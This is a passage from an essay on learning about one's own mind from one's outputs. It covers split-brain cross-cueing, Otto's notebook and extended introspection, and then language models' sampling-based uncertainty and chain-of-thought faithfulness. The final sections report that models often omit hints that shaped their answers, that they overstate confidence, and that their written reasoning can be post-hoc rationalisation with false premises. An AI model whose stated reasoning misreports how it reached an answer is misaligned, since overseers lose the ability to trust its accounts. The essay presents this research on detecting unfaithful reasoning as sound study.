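People often fail to notice such a fault. More than 60% of the participants missed at least one swap, and as in the choice-blindness experiments, those who were fooled often took the false evidence as their own. Nothing in their experience indicated that the sound had been altered. People who rely on hearing themselves therefore assume that nothing is interfering with what they hear. That assumption is safe in ordinary life, where nobody replaces a speaker's voice before she hears it, but it would be much less safe where such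 interference was common.

### A frown from the other hemisphere

Some people have had to learn from their own voice and movements because they lost a connection inside the brain. Surgeons have occasionally treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. According to *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, most of the evidence comes from a fairly small group of patients, some of whom also lost other connecting fibres. If a picture appears to the left of the point where such a patient is looking, only his right hemisphere receives it. His left hemisphere controls speech, so he typically says he saw nothing, but his left hand can draw the object.

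Michael Gazzaniga, who began studying these patients with Roger Sperry at the California Institute of Technology, described an exception in 1967. He flashed a red or green light to a patient's right hemisphere and asked him to name the colour. The patient could only guess, and at first he did no better than chance, but his score improved when Gazzaniga allowed him a second guess. If the light was red and he guessed "red", he stuck to his answer, but if he guessed "green", he frowned, shook his head and said that he had meant red.

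Gazzaniga proposed that the right hemisphere had seen the red light and heard the wrong answer. It could not speak, but it could produce a frown and a shake of the head. The left hemisphere felt these movements and changed the answer. Gazzaniga called this *cross-cueing*. In 1968, Sperry reported similar frowns and head shakes when patients' speaking hemispheres made obvious mistakes.

One frown is enough to settle a choice between two colours, but a patient who frowned at each wrong guess would need an average of five guesses to find the right one of nine digits. In 1971, Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard described a patient, L.B., who seemed to use a more efficient method. He could name digits flashed to his right hemisphere, but took longer over the larger ones. He may have been counting silently until some small signal from the right hemisphere prompted him to stop.

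The patient with the coloured lights knows the colour by the time he corrects himself, at least if his frowns reliably follow mistakes. In that case his method works for a reason, and a different light would have led to a different final answer. He may not know how he knows, since he may simply feel that the first answer was wrong. He explains the correction by saying that he had meant red all along. On Gazzaniga's account, the hemisphere that said "green" was guessing and had not meant red, so he seems to have made up the earlier intention even though he is right about the light.

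Whether he also gains *self*-knowledge depends on how many subjects there are. If the patient is one person, he has learned from his own face that he had, in some sense, seen red. If the operation left two minds, as some philosophers have suggested, the speaking mind has learned from the frown what the other mind saw, and it misidentifies the subject when it says "I". Neither interpretation makes the route from the light to the final answer deviant.

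Researchers often treat cross-cueing as a nuisance. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two split-brain patients could say whether and where something had appeared on either side, and argued that the patients' consciousness was still unified. Gazzaniga and others replied that the patients might have been cueing themselves. Experimenters have to exclude such cues to find out what can pass between the hemispheres inside the brain, as Lindsey did with a model's own text. But a patient who uses a cue may still know the answer.

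Some apparent cross-cueing may really be internal communication between the hemispheres. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025) compares three patients whose surgeons cut the whole corpus callosum with one who kept only the splenium, the part at the back. The three showed the usual disconnection, but the fourth performed tests of touch and language, as well as vision, as if his corpus callosum were intact. Researchers therefore need to check which fibres a patient has left before attributing his performance to cross-cueing.

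*Visual integration across fixation* (2023) describes another patient, DDC, who was very poor at matching two things shown on opposite sides of his visual field but was very confident in his answers. When a task forced him to work deliberately and in sequence, he could combine information from the two sides. This slower process might use cues from his own behaviour or a surviving path through the brain. His confidence in his faster answers suggests that people can fail to notice a missing internal connection, just as they can fail to notice a swapped word.

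### D.F. and the shape of her hand

Carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 left a woman known as D.F. almost unable to recognise shapes by sight. She could not say how a slot was tilted, or turn a card in her hand to match the angle. But when asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it the right way as she reached. She also opened her fingers to match the width of a block she was about to pick up, though she could not say how wide it was. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner concluded that the brain has one visual pathway for recognising things and another for guiding movement, and that the poisoning had mainly damaged the first.

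Her movements therefore depended on information that she could not report, but she might be able to learn it from the movements themselves. Murphy, Racicot and Goodale tested this in 1996 and found that she was better at telling shapes apart when she could reach for them. They suggested that she was using cues from her own movement. If her hand opened wide as it approached a block, for example, she could tell that the block was wide. On this account, the causal chain runs from the block to her eyes, through the surviving visual pathway to her hand, and then to her judgement.

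Thomas Schenk and Milner found a similar improvement in 2006, when D.F. judged the shapes of objects while reaching for them. But their control experiments suggested that she wasn't relying on feeling the position of her hand or monitoring the commands she sent to it. They proposed that preparing to grasp an object gave her some access to the visual information within the movement pathway. The benefit disappeared when the objects differed in shape but not in width, so she was probably using the width information that guided her grip.

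These explanations differ on whether information reached her through her own output. In the first, she learns from what her hand does. In the second, reaching makes an internal route available, and she learns nothing from the hand's position. Her judgement improves while she is moving in either case, so the difference is easy to miss. Schenk and Milner's controls support the internal route in their task, though she may have used another method in the earlier one.

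Either way, D.F. learned mainly about the object. "That one is wider" is a judgement about a block, even if her hand helped her reach it. She could also have learned something about herself, by reasoning that her hand had opened wide and so some part of her must have registered a wide block. That would be self-knowledge by inference, and it would be fairly reliable, because her grip did depend on what that part of her had registered. An observer with a ruler and a video camera could reach the same conclusion about her, but it's hard to see why this should count against her own.

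D.F. may also have learned to replace the visible movement with an imagined one. In 1997, Chris Dijkerman and Milner studied how she copied slanted lines and found evidence suggesting that she imagined tracing them.

### Talking to oneself

Dennett describes a similar change in *Consciousness Explained*, in an account of how people might have started talking to themselves. He imagines early humans who habitually asked one another for help and answered when they could. One day, one of them asked a question when nobody else was there. Hearing his own question prompted him to answer it, just as a companion's question would have.

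Dennett argues that telling oneself something one already knows can be useful. One part of the brain may hold information that another part needs but cannot get, because no suitable connection has evolved between them. If the first part can cause speech and the second can use what the ears pick up, talking creates a path through the air between them, which Dennett calls a "virtual wire". He thinks people later learned to mutter under their breath and then to talk silently, which kept the benefit without letting others hear.

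Dennett admits that the story is speculative, and he warned that the anecdotes about split-brain patients' ingenious tricks might have been influenced by researchers' hopes of finding them. Children often talk aloud while they work on a problem, and do so less as they grow older. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky had argued that this talk turns into inner speech, a claim with better support than Dennett's story.

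Dennett's account is a problem for anyone who thinks that people cannot gain knowledge by observing their own speech or movements. Suppose a woman can remember where she left her keys only by asking herself aloud and listening to her answer. Over several months, the question becomes a murmur and then a thought. If her answers were just as accurate at the start, and depended on the same memory, her method has become more private but no more reliable.

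Practice doesn't always have such a good result. People tend to answer a spoken question whether or not any part of their brain has the information, as the shoppers' explanations of their choice of stockings suggest. The woman with the keys finds out whether she was right when she looks in the drawer, the patient with the lights got a frown when he was wrong, and a baby learning to talk can compare her sounds with those she hears from others. Because they can correct their mistakes, what starts as a trick can become an ordinary skill. But someone who asks herself why she chose a career, and listens to the answer for twenty years, may become more fluent without becoming more accurate, because she has no way to find out when she is wrong.

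## Otto's notebook and self-knowledge from records outside the head

If the woman who has to ask herself where she left her keys wrote the answer down instead of saying it, she could consult it again next week, and after some years she might have no other memory of such things. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that a written record used in this way can be part of a person's mind. If they are right, someone who checks her notes to find out what she believes may be looking at the belief itself.

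### Otto and Inga

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often do this just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to call the turning "thought" only when it happens in the head. According to their parity principle, a process outside the head counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head.

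Clark and Chalmers then apply the same reasoning to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Philosophers call this a standing belief, and call a belief occurrent while the person has it in mind. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto also had a standing belief about the museum, and that it was partly in his notebook.

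Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows.

1. The entries in Otto's notebook play the same causal role as the standing beliefs in his brain.
2. The standing beliefs in his brain are mental states of his.
3. Anything that plays the same causal role as one of a person's mental states is also a mental state of that person.
4. Therefore the entries in Otto's notebook are mental states of his.

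Most notebooks would not satisfy premise 1. Clark and Chalmers point to four features of Otto's: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since people may also acquire beliefs subliminally or through tampering with their memory. In a later defence, *Memento's Revenge*, Clark says that a book in his home library would not qualify. He also rules out Google on a phone, because people don't automatically endorse what they find there.

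Many readers respond that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he looks. Clark answers that nobody describes Inga as believing that her memory holds the address and then retrieving it. In his view, Otto simply uses his notebook, as Inga uses her memory.

### "Do you believe the museum is on 53rd Street?"

In *Extending Introspection*, Schwengerer imagines meeting Otto in New York and asking whether he *believes* that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto finds the entry in his notebook and says that he does. He may have consulted evidence about his belief, like the man who saw his clenched jaw in a shop window, or the belief itself.

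The philosopher Sven Bernecker thinks that such a question counts against Clark and Chalmers. He argues that Otto would not need to look in the notebook if he had known its contents all along, so there is no reason to credit him with the belief. Carter and Kallestrup, in *Extended Cognition and Propositional Memory*, reply that by this reasoning Inga would lack the belief too, since she has to consult her memory. Their reply seems fair, because people often can't say whether they believe something until they have tried to recall it, and nobody concludes that they had no belief before.

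Schwengerer assumes that Clark and Chalmers are right and asks what kind of self-knowledge Otto has. It doesn't look like ordinary introspection, because Schwengerer could read the same page and learn the same thing about Otto. But Otto isn't interpreting his own behaviour, as people do in Bem's theory. Schwengerer argues that Otto needn't treat the entry as evidence that he wrote it, because typed notes on a phone show no handwriting and Otto could rely on them without knowing who typed them. He therefore proposes a separate kind of self-knowledge, "extended introspection", which follows this rule: if your notebook contains the statement that *p*, believe that you believe that *p*.

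On Schwengerer's account, Otto cannot be mistaken when he follows this rule. He automatically endorses whatever he reads in the notebook, and to endorse something is to believe it, so he has the belief by the time he reports it. The entry is both his basis for the report and what makes the report true. Usually these are different, as when a person believes that the sun is shining because of how things look to her, but her belief is true because the sun is shining.

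The guarantee is weaker than it seems, because it would hold even if the notebook were not part of Otto's mind. A woman who trusted her newspaper completely could follow the same rule with the newspaper and never be wrong, since reading each statement would make her believe it. But she would not be learning what she believed before she read it. Otto discovers a belief only if he already had it, and Schwengerer's rule can't establish that he did. For that, the entry itself has to be part of a belief, as Clark and Chalmers claim it is.

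### Output as evidence and output as part of the state

In most of the cases discussed so far, a person's or model's output is *evidence* of a state. The man would still be angry if his jaw relaxed, and Gemini's temperature setting would be the same if it had never written about elephants. If Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's notebook entry is *part* of his belief about where the museum is, and he would lose that belief if the page were torn out. They also describe Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but whose notebook mistakenly gives the address as 51st Street, and they say he believes the museum is on 51st Street. Changing the evidence of a state can make a person wrong about that state, but on their view, changing the notebook entry changes the belief itself.

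A critic may call a self-report deviant because the route to it left the system and came back in through the senses. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the route never left the system. Clark and Chalmers say that, from the standpoint of the whole system, information passing from notebook to brain is not perception. This would remove the critic's reason for suspicion, but it would not prove that the route was sound, since the climber's deviant chain also stayed inside him.

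The defence also covers only some loops. Clark and Chalmers apply it to beliefs, and they allow that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the head. It would be strange to say that the photograph a participant chose was part of her preference for that face. Loops in which the output is only evidence of a mental state need a different defence.

A 1966 case from the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher involves a deviant causal loop outside the body. A man sees a car accident and tells a friend about it. A blow to the head then wipes out his memory, and later the friend tells him the story back. What he saw is a cause of what he now believes, by way of his own words, but he doesn't *remember* the accident, because he has only learned about it again. He still knows what happened, since his friend was honest and got the facts from him. So a causal chain that is deviant as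 a route to memory can still be a good route to knowledge.

Bernecker holds that remembering requires a stored trace, or an unbroken series of traces, connecting the original belief with the later one. He doesn't object to the chain's passing outside Otto's body, since we can imagine removing part of a brain, storing it and reattaching it without destroying the memories in it. Carter and Kallestrup illustrate the trace requirement with two invented people. Joggo forgets his computer password but recognises it when the helpdesk tells him what it is. He remembers it, because the prompt revived something he had stored. Memo bought a yearbook so that he would not have to remember his classmates' names, and when he reads them there years later, he can see what they are but doesn't remember them.

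Otto looks a lot like Memo. Carter and Kallestrup argue that he is like Inga instead, provided that the notebook entry is itself a standing belief, because the entry supplies the missing trace. Whether Otto remembers the address or learns it afresh each time therefore depends on whether the notebook is part of his mind, but he can know the address either way.

### The mathematician's pencil

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being causally coupled to a mind with being part of one. In "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter of Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010), they joke that by this reasoning a pencil coupled to a mathematician thinks that two and two make four. On their view, Otto's constant interaction with his notebook only makes it a useful tool. Robert Rupert agrees that outside resources can influence thinking without being part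 of it. According to Carter and Kallestrup, he also points out that human memory has features that notebooks lack. For example, learning one thing can interfere with remembering another.

Clark accepts that a notebook doesn't think on its own, but he points out that a single neuron doesn't either. He says the role each plays in a larger system is what matters. He answers Rupert by imagining intelligent Martians whose memories are free of interference. We would surely still say that they remembered things.

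Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling alone is not enough, but the argument for Otto's notebook relies on more than coupling. Its third premise is about having the same causal role, and a pencil doesn't store beliefs that guide what the mathematician does next. The dispute is about how similar two roles have to be, and it's hard to see how examples involving pencils and Martians could settle that.

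If Adams and Aizawa are right, the notebook entry is evidence of what Otto believed when he wrote it. It would be good evidence, since he writes down what he takes to be true and rarely has reason to do otherwise. He could still learn about his beliefs from it. A defender of Otto's method would have to argue that evidence is a proper source of self-knowledge, and could not rely on the claim that Otto never looked outside his own mind.

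### Two readers of one notebook

Gertler's argument relies on privileged access. She imagines that Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. The brothers share one notebook, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. Often they can't tell who wrote an entry. If the notebook is part of both their minds, the twins share a single belief about the museum, rather than having two beliefs that agree, and neither has privileged access to it.

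Perhaps Otto still has an advantage in finding out what *Otto* believes, since he only has to read the notebook, whereas Ingo must also establish that Otto relies on it. Gertler replies with a case in which somebody secretly replaces Otto's notebook for an hour, which is too short for the replacement to become part of his mind. The replacement is identical except that it gives the museum's address as 51st Street. If Otto consults it to find out what he has believed about the museum, he will get the answer wrong, because he assumes what Ingo would have to establish, that this is the notebook Otto has been relying on.

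Gertler accepts that Otto could truly say "I believe it's on 51st Street" after reading the copy, since he would then believe it. She concludes that only occurrent states are mental in the strict sense, and that standing beliefs are mental only because they can become occurrent or shape occurrent thought. Clark and Chalmers had dismissed this position because it would reduce the self to a bundle of passing states. Gertler answers that such states can belong together because they have a common source, like cars from the same factory, even though the factory isn't a car.

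Gertler's solution does not help a critic who approves of Inga's method but not Otto's. She keeps the parity between notebook and memory and rejects premise 2, so Inga's stored belief also falls outside the mind. If looking up a record outside the mind could never give self-knowledge, Inga would not know that she believes the museum is on 53rd Street when she recalls it.

Clark takes the opposite view of the shared notebook. He thinks nobody else can read a person's stored memories merely because of present-day biology, and that if scientists found a way to tap into those memories, they would still belong to that person. This is a serious problem for the observer premise. It implies that people who had known their own beliefs by recalling them would lose this knowledge once such a device came into use, although nothing in their heads had changed.

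Schwengerer argues that Otto keeps a small privilege in knowing his own beliefs, even though others can read his notebook. When Otto reads an entry, the belief becomes occurrent, so he can truly say that he is thinking of it now. Someone who reads the notebook while Otto is asleep learns only that he has a standing belief. Schwengerer extends the point to a man who stores his notes online and views them through augmented-reality glasses. FBI agents watching him through the glasses might learn more about his beliefs than he does, but they could only infer which ones he had in mind, because he might appear to be reading a note when he was not.

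### Writing down the self-report

Otto's entry is about a museum. In *Extended Self-Knowledge*, Carter and Pritchard (2018) imagine another man, Otto\*, who also writes down what he learns about his own beliefs, feelings and desires, because he would otherwise forget it. They consider three objections to calling the result ordinary self-knowledge. The first is that Otto\* learns about his mind indirectly, by reading about it. The second is that when a lot depended on it, other people would ask to see the notebook rather than take his word. The third is that Inga could also learn about his mind by reading the notebook.

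Carter and Pritchard reply that if Otto\* uses his notebook as automatically as Inga uses her memory, his access is no less direct than hers and his word deserves the same authority. They grant that his method isn't private but deny that introspection has to be, since the three minimal conditions in the Stanford entry on introspection don't require privacy.

Those conditions fit Otto\* badly. An entry about last month's jealousy doesn't concern the present, and he could read a stranger's diary in the same way. But he can have self-knowledge without introspecting, so it matters more what his notebook contains. Suppose he has written "I am jealous of my brother." If Clark and Chalmers are right, this entry may be part of his *belief* that he is jealous. But it is only evidence of the jealousy, not part of it, and it goes out of date if he stops being jealous. Schwengerer's guarantee doesn't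 help, because automatic endorsement ensures only that Otto\* believes he is jealous.

Even so, written evidence can be better than memory. Carter and Pritchard note that people more easily recall beliefs that stand out, and personal matters from adolescence and early adulthood, whereas a notebook preserves dull entries as well as striking ones. The students who misremembered their earlier opinions after writing an essay against them could have learned what they had really thought from a note written the week before. The note would not have been part of their present view, since they no longer agreed with it, but it would have been excellent evidence of their old one.

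### Forged entries

Other people can alter Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that the mere possibility of tampering doesn't deprive her of her beliefs. They leave open what Otto believes if somebody has actually changed an entry. If he can only believe what he has endorsed in the past, a forged entry is not his belief until he reads and accepts it. If past endorsement is unnecessary, the entry may become his belief before he reads it. The forger would then have changed Otto's mind without his noticing, and Otto would be right about what he believes even though he was wrong about where the museum is.

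The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks the danger of tampering marks a real boundary. The parts of a body have evolved to cooperate, but other people can reach a notebook, and some may want to deceive its owner. People therefore check what they perceive in ways they don't check information from inside the body. Clark answers that they don't check everything. In experiments on "change blindness", viewers often miss major changes to a film scene while attending to something else. He suggests that when people stop checking an outside source, the case for counting it as part of their minds becomes stronger.

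But people who don't check are also easy to fool, like the participants who defended a photograph they had rejected. Otto's notebook works like a memory because he endorses its entries automatically, and for the same reason he would accept a forged one. He would be safer if he examined the handwriting of every entry first, but then he would be treating the notebook as evidence rather than as memory. So relying on the notebook in the way that would make it part of his mind doesn't make it any more trustworthy.

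Gertler makes a related point by imagining Elsa, whose thoughts are controlled by an evil demon. The demon is always there, Elsa needs no effort to receive the beliefs he gives her, and she can't help accepting them. She once agreed to the arrangement, thinking he was virtuous. This seems to satisfy all four of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, yet it is hard to accept that the demon is part of Elsa's mind. Clark and Chalmers could insist that he is, but then a source could be part of someone's mind and still be thoroughly corrupt.

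The boundary of a language model is no clearer than the boundary of Otto's mind. In a footnote, Comșa and Shanahan ask where "internal" ends, and Zakharova reports the philosopher Jonathan Birch's claim that a conversation log is an external store. Birch's claim doesn't settle whether the log can be part of a model's state, because Otto's notebook is also an external store. A sentence that a model writes about elephants is only evidence of the sampling temperature that shaped it. It is harder to say whether a plan that a model writes out and then follows is evidence of its intention or part of it.

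## Systems that consult their own answers or written reasoning

Engineers design some systems to use their own output. In one kind, a model answers the same question many times, and the system bases its confidence on how much the answers agree. In another, a model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, and then explains the answer by citing that reasoning. The observer premise would rule out both methods because anyone could read the text, but their actual weaknesses have little to do with who can read it.

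### Ten answers to one question

Because a language model draws its tokens at random, it can answer the same question differently each time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets may name the right protein variant on one attempt and a similar but wrong one on the next.

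1. Put the question to the model several times (they used ten) and keep every answer.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

In the simplest version, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ_c *p_c* ln *p_c*

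where *p_c* is the share of answers in group *c*. Suppose a model names the river that flows through Bordeaux ten times, and nine answers mean the Garonne and one means the Dordogne. The entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. Asked when an obscure painter was born, the model gives one year four times and two other years three times each. The entropy is now −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09, which is close to the maximum for three groups (1.10). Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones 2.30.

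Ten samples give only a rough estimate. A model that would name the Garonne 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of naming it in at least nine of the ten. A low sampling temperature can also make a nearly even split look like certainty. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, the first will appear about 98% of the time at 0.1. Errors can also arise when answers are grouped. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a satellite broadcaster launched its digital service, their software separated answers that gave the full date from those that gave only the year, and treated the model as uncertain.

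### How well agreement predicts error

A common test of such methods measures how often they give more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 79.0% on average. Farquhar and colleagues also tried showing a model a list of its own sampled answers and asking whether its best answer was true, which scored 69.8%. So counting the answers worked better than having the model read and judge them, though the second method seemed to improve with larger models.

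Unlike many newer models, the models in that study did not reason at length before answering. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that do reason this way, on 17 tasks. They measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and compared it with the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the models stated alongside their answers.

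| Method | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 71.3% | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Agreement, eight samples | 79.4% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Stated confidence, averaged over eight samples | 81.4% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Both combined, two samples | 84.2% | 80.2% | 74.9% |
| Both combined, eight samples | 88.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

Combining stated confidence with agreement across two samples beat either method alone with eight, so each must provide information that the other lacks. Stated confidence did well here, whereas *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found agreement more accurate for both of the models it covered. But a reasoning model states its confidence after writing out its reasoning, which it can consult, so even a single statement of confidence may depend on the model's own output.

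Researchers can also bypass a model's words by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether its answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe's confidence with the confidence stated by a forecasting model. On average, the probe's confidence differed from the model's actual accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and the stated confidence differed by 9.3 points. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. The activations evidently held information that the model's statements distorted. But it was outsiders who read the activations, using a probe they had trained on questions with known outcomes. The model could not use the probe's results unless someone passed them on.

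### What the samples reveal

A system can use repeated sampling to learn how it tends to answer a question under particular settings. A tendency to answer "the Garonne" is simply a tendency to produce answers with that meaning, so no evidence of it could be more direct than the answers themselves. A clenched jaw is less direct evidence of anger, since a man can be angry without clenching his jaw. Even an engineer with a copy of the network can't look the tendency up. The network gives probabilities for one token at a time, so to find the probability of a *meaning* she would have to add up the probabilities of every sentence that could express it. In practice, she would have to sample too.

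Models also seem to need to see their own answers to describe well how they are disposed to answer. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarise the answers they might give to a question, for example "probably Paris, but possibly Marseille". They scored each summary by how well it could replace a set of real samples when another model had to predict missing words in a new answer, with lower scores being better. Qwen2.5 72B scored 84 when it summarised 20 of its own sampled answers, compared with 91 when it gave only its most likely answer, 94 when it described the possibilities, and 96 when it reasoned about them first. Summarising 20 samples beat giving the single answer for 15 of the 16 models in the main comparison, and for all four reasoning models tested separately. Without samples, Qwen often overstated its uncertainty. For 36%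 of questions, its reasoned summary offered several answers although its samples all agreed.

Anyone who can run the model can collect the same samples. People who read sets of Qwen's answers summarised them about as well as Qwen did, scoring 90 to its 88 on the same questions. By Song and colleagues' definition, the model is not introspecting, because an outsider can do as well with no more computation. But the model's knowledge is no worse because others can get it too, just as a runner who times herself over a mile still knows how fast she can run it if her coach also times her.

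Whether the system itself has the result matters more. In Farquhar and colleagues' main experiments, the researchers' software collected the answers and a different model grouped them, so the models that gave the answers never received the result. A system does have this knowledge, and uses it, if it samples its own answers, counts the groups they fall into and declines to reply when there are many.

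The system must also be right that the answers are its own. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) recounts how another researcher tried to switch off the reasoning of a model hosted by a company. The company's software accepted the instruction but did not carry it out. A system that collected its samples through such a service could accurately describe the wrong configuration. This is the same risk of misidentification as in the example of the crossed legs in the mirror.

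### A model that is wrong every time

Users usually want to know whether an answer is right, and a model's tendency to repeat it can be a poor guide. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 88% on the varying errors but 46% on the repeated ones, slightly worse than guessing. A probe of the model's activations dropped less, from 92% to 79%. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but not far fewer repeated ones.

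The pattern is similar for common misconceptions, which models can learn from their training data. On questions designed to elicit them, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports scores of 58% for semantic entropy and 77% to 92% for probes. Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that their method, semantic entropy, would not help with systematic mistakes.

In these cases, the system can still be right about itself. A man who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so whenever anyone asks. His consistency is good evidence of what he believes, but not of what the capital is. Likewise, a model that always gives the same wrong answer can truthfully report that it would nearly always give that answer. The report is mistaken only if it adds that the answer is therefore probably right.

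A second model can help catch repeated errors. When Tan and colleagues also gave their probe another model's activations, its score on Llama's repeated errors rose from 79% to 87%. The models seldom shared such errors. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated a mistake on a question, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. An outsider can therefore be better placed than the model to judge whether the model's answer is correct.

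In other tests, models had little or no advantage over other models in judging their own correctness. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B learned to predict with 77.6% accuracy whether it could answer a question, while Qwen2.5 72B predicted the same thing about Llama with 78.2% accuracy. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared probes of a model's own activations with probes of other models' activations. On full test sets, the model's own activations generally gave no clear advantage. On questions that one model got right and the other wrong, they gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematics. A model's activations therefore seem to hold some private information about whether it will recall a fact correctly.

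Written reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with their reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. With the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the figure rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made the models right more often. On average, the share of questions they got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so taking the most common answer remained about as useful as before.

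Agreement among a system's answers can also come from a different disposition than it seems to. Althoubi describes work by Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%. Part of the agreement had come from a preference for certain positions in the list. A system that asks itself the same question ten times with the options in the same order could mistake a habit of choosing option B for a settled view of the subject. It could check for this by changing the order.

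### Reasoning that the answer may not need

In the second loop, the system consults the reasoning it wrote before answering, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, adds them, and answers 408. When a user asks how it got the answer, it cites these steps.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two causal paths from a question to a model's answer. In one, the question shapes the written reasoning, which shapes the answer. In the other, the question leads directly to the answer. If only the first path operates, the text is a working step, and changing it would change the answer. If only the second does, the text is a rationalisation, and the model would have given the same answer without it. The transcript can be the same in both cases, and so can the model's later explanation, because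 the model reads the same steps. Asking the model how it reached the answer is therefore a poor way to find out which path it used.

Unlike a rationalisation, a working step helps produce the model's answer, so it is more than evidence of how the model reached it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to treat written reasoning as an "externalized computational state", which would make it part of the process, much as Otto's notebook entry would be part of his belief.

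### Hints, cuts and planted errors

Researchers test what role the text plays by changing the prompt or the reasoning itself. A common method is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the prompt claims that a Stanford professor favours an option the model did not originally choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

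A model's written reasoning often omits a hint that influenced its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The rate varies greatly with the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

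In these cases the reasoning leaves out a cause, but the answer may still depend on the reasoning, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues. For example, the professor's supposed opinion might lead a model to give more weight to certain facts, and the model's written weighing of those facts might then determine the answer. To locate a hint's influence, *Thought Branches* (2025) generates new continuations from different points in the reasoning and compares their answers.

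A more direct test is to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models given only the question were right 1.5% of the time, and their accuracy rose gradually as they wrote more steps. They could already give the correct answer after the first step in fewer than 5% of the cases they eventually got right. The models needed the written steps for these tasks. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that steps typically stop influencing the answer 70% to 85% of the way through, so later steps have almost no effect on it, even if they read like careful checking.

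Cutting the text is an imperfect test because, as *CRoS* (2026) points out, it also removes information. Models rewarded in training for reasoning that mattered under this test wrote shorter and less informative text, and their answers may have changed after a cut because those answers were closer to guesses. An answer that survives a cut may also have depended on the text when it was there, just as a man who knows his way home may still follow the road signs. Researchers can instead plant an error in the reasoning and see whether the model follows it. If the model carries on from "17 × 4 is 58" to an answer of 398, it is using that line.

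Probes can show whether a model has settled on an answer before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that the models it studied often had. Experimenters could read the eventual answer from a model's activations and change the answer by altering them. Some of the reasoning that followed supported the new, wrong answer with false premises, and some did not support it at all. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports an opposite case. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe predicted the model's decision about as well as a method that used only the text (64% to 68%, against 63%). At the end of the reasoning, the probe scored 97.6%. The low earlier scores are better evidence that the model had not yet decided than the high final score is, because a probe applied that late may be picking up what the model has just written.

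These findings are compatible because the role of the reasoning depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites earlier work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model that can recall an answer can write anything before giving it, but a model that has to combine many intermediate results may have nowhere to keep them except in its written reasoning.

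### When a model can cite its own reasoning

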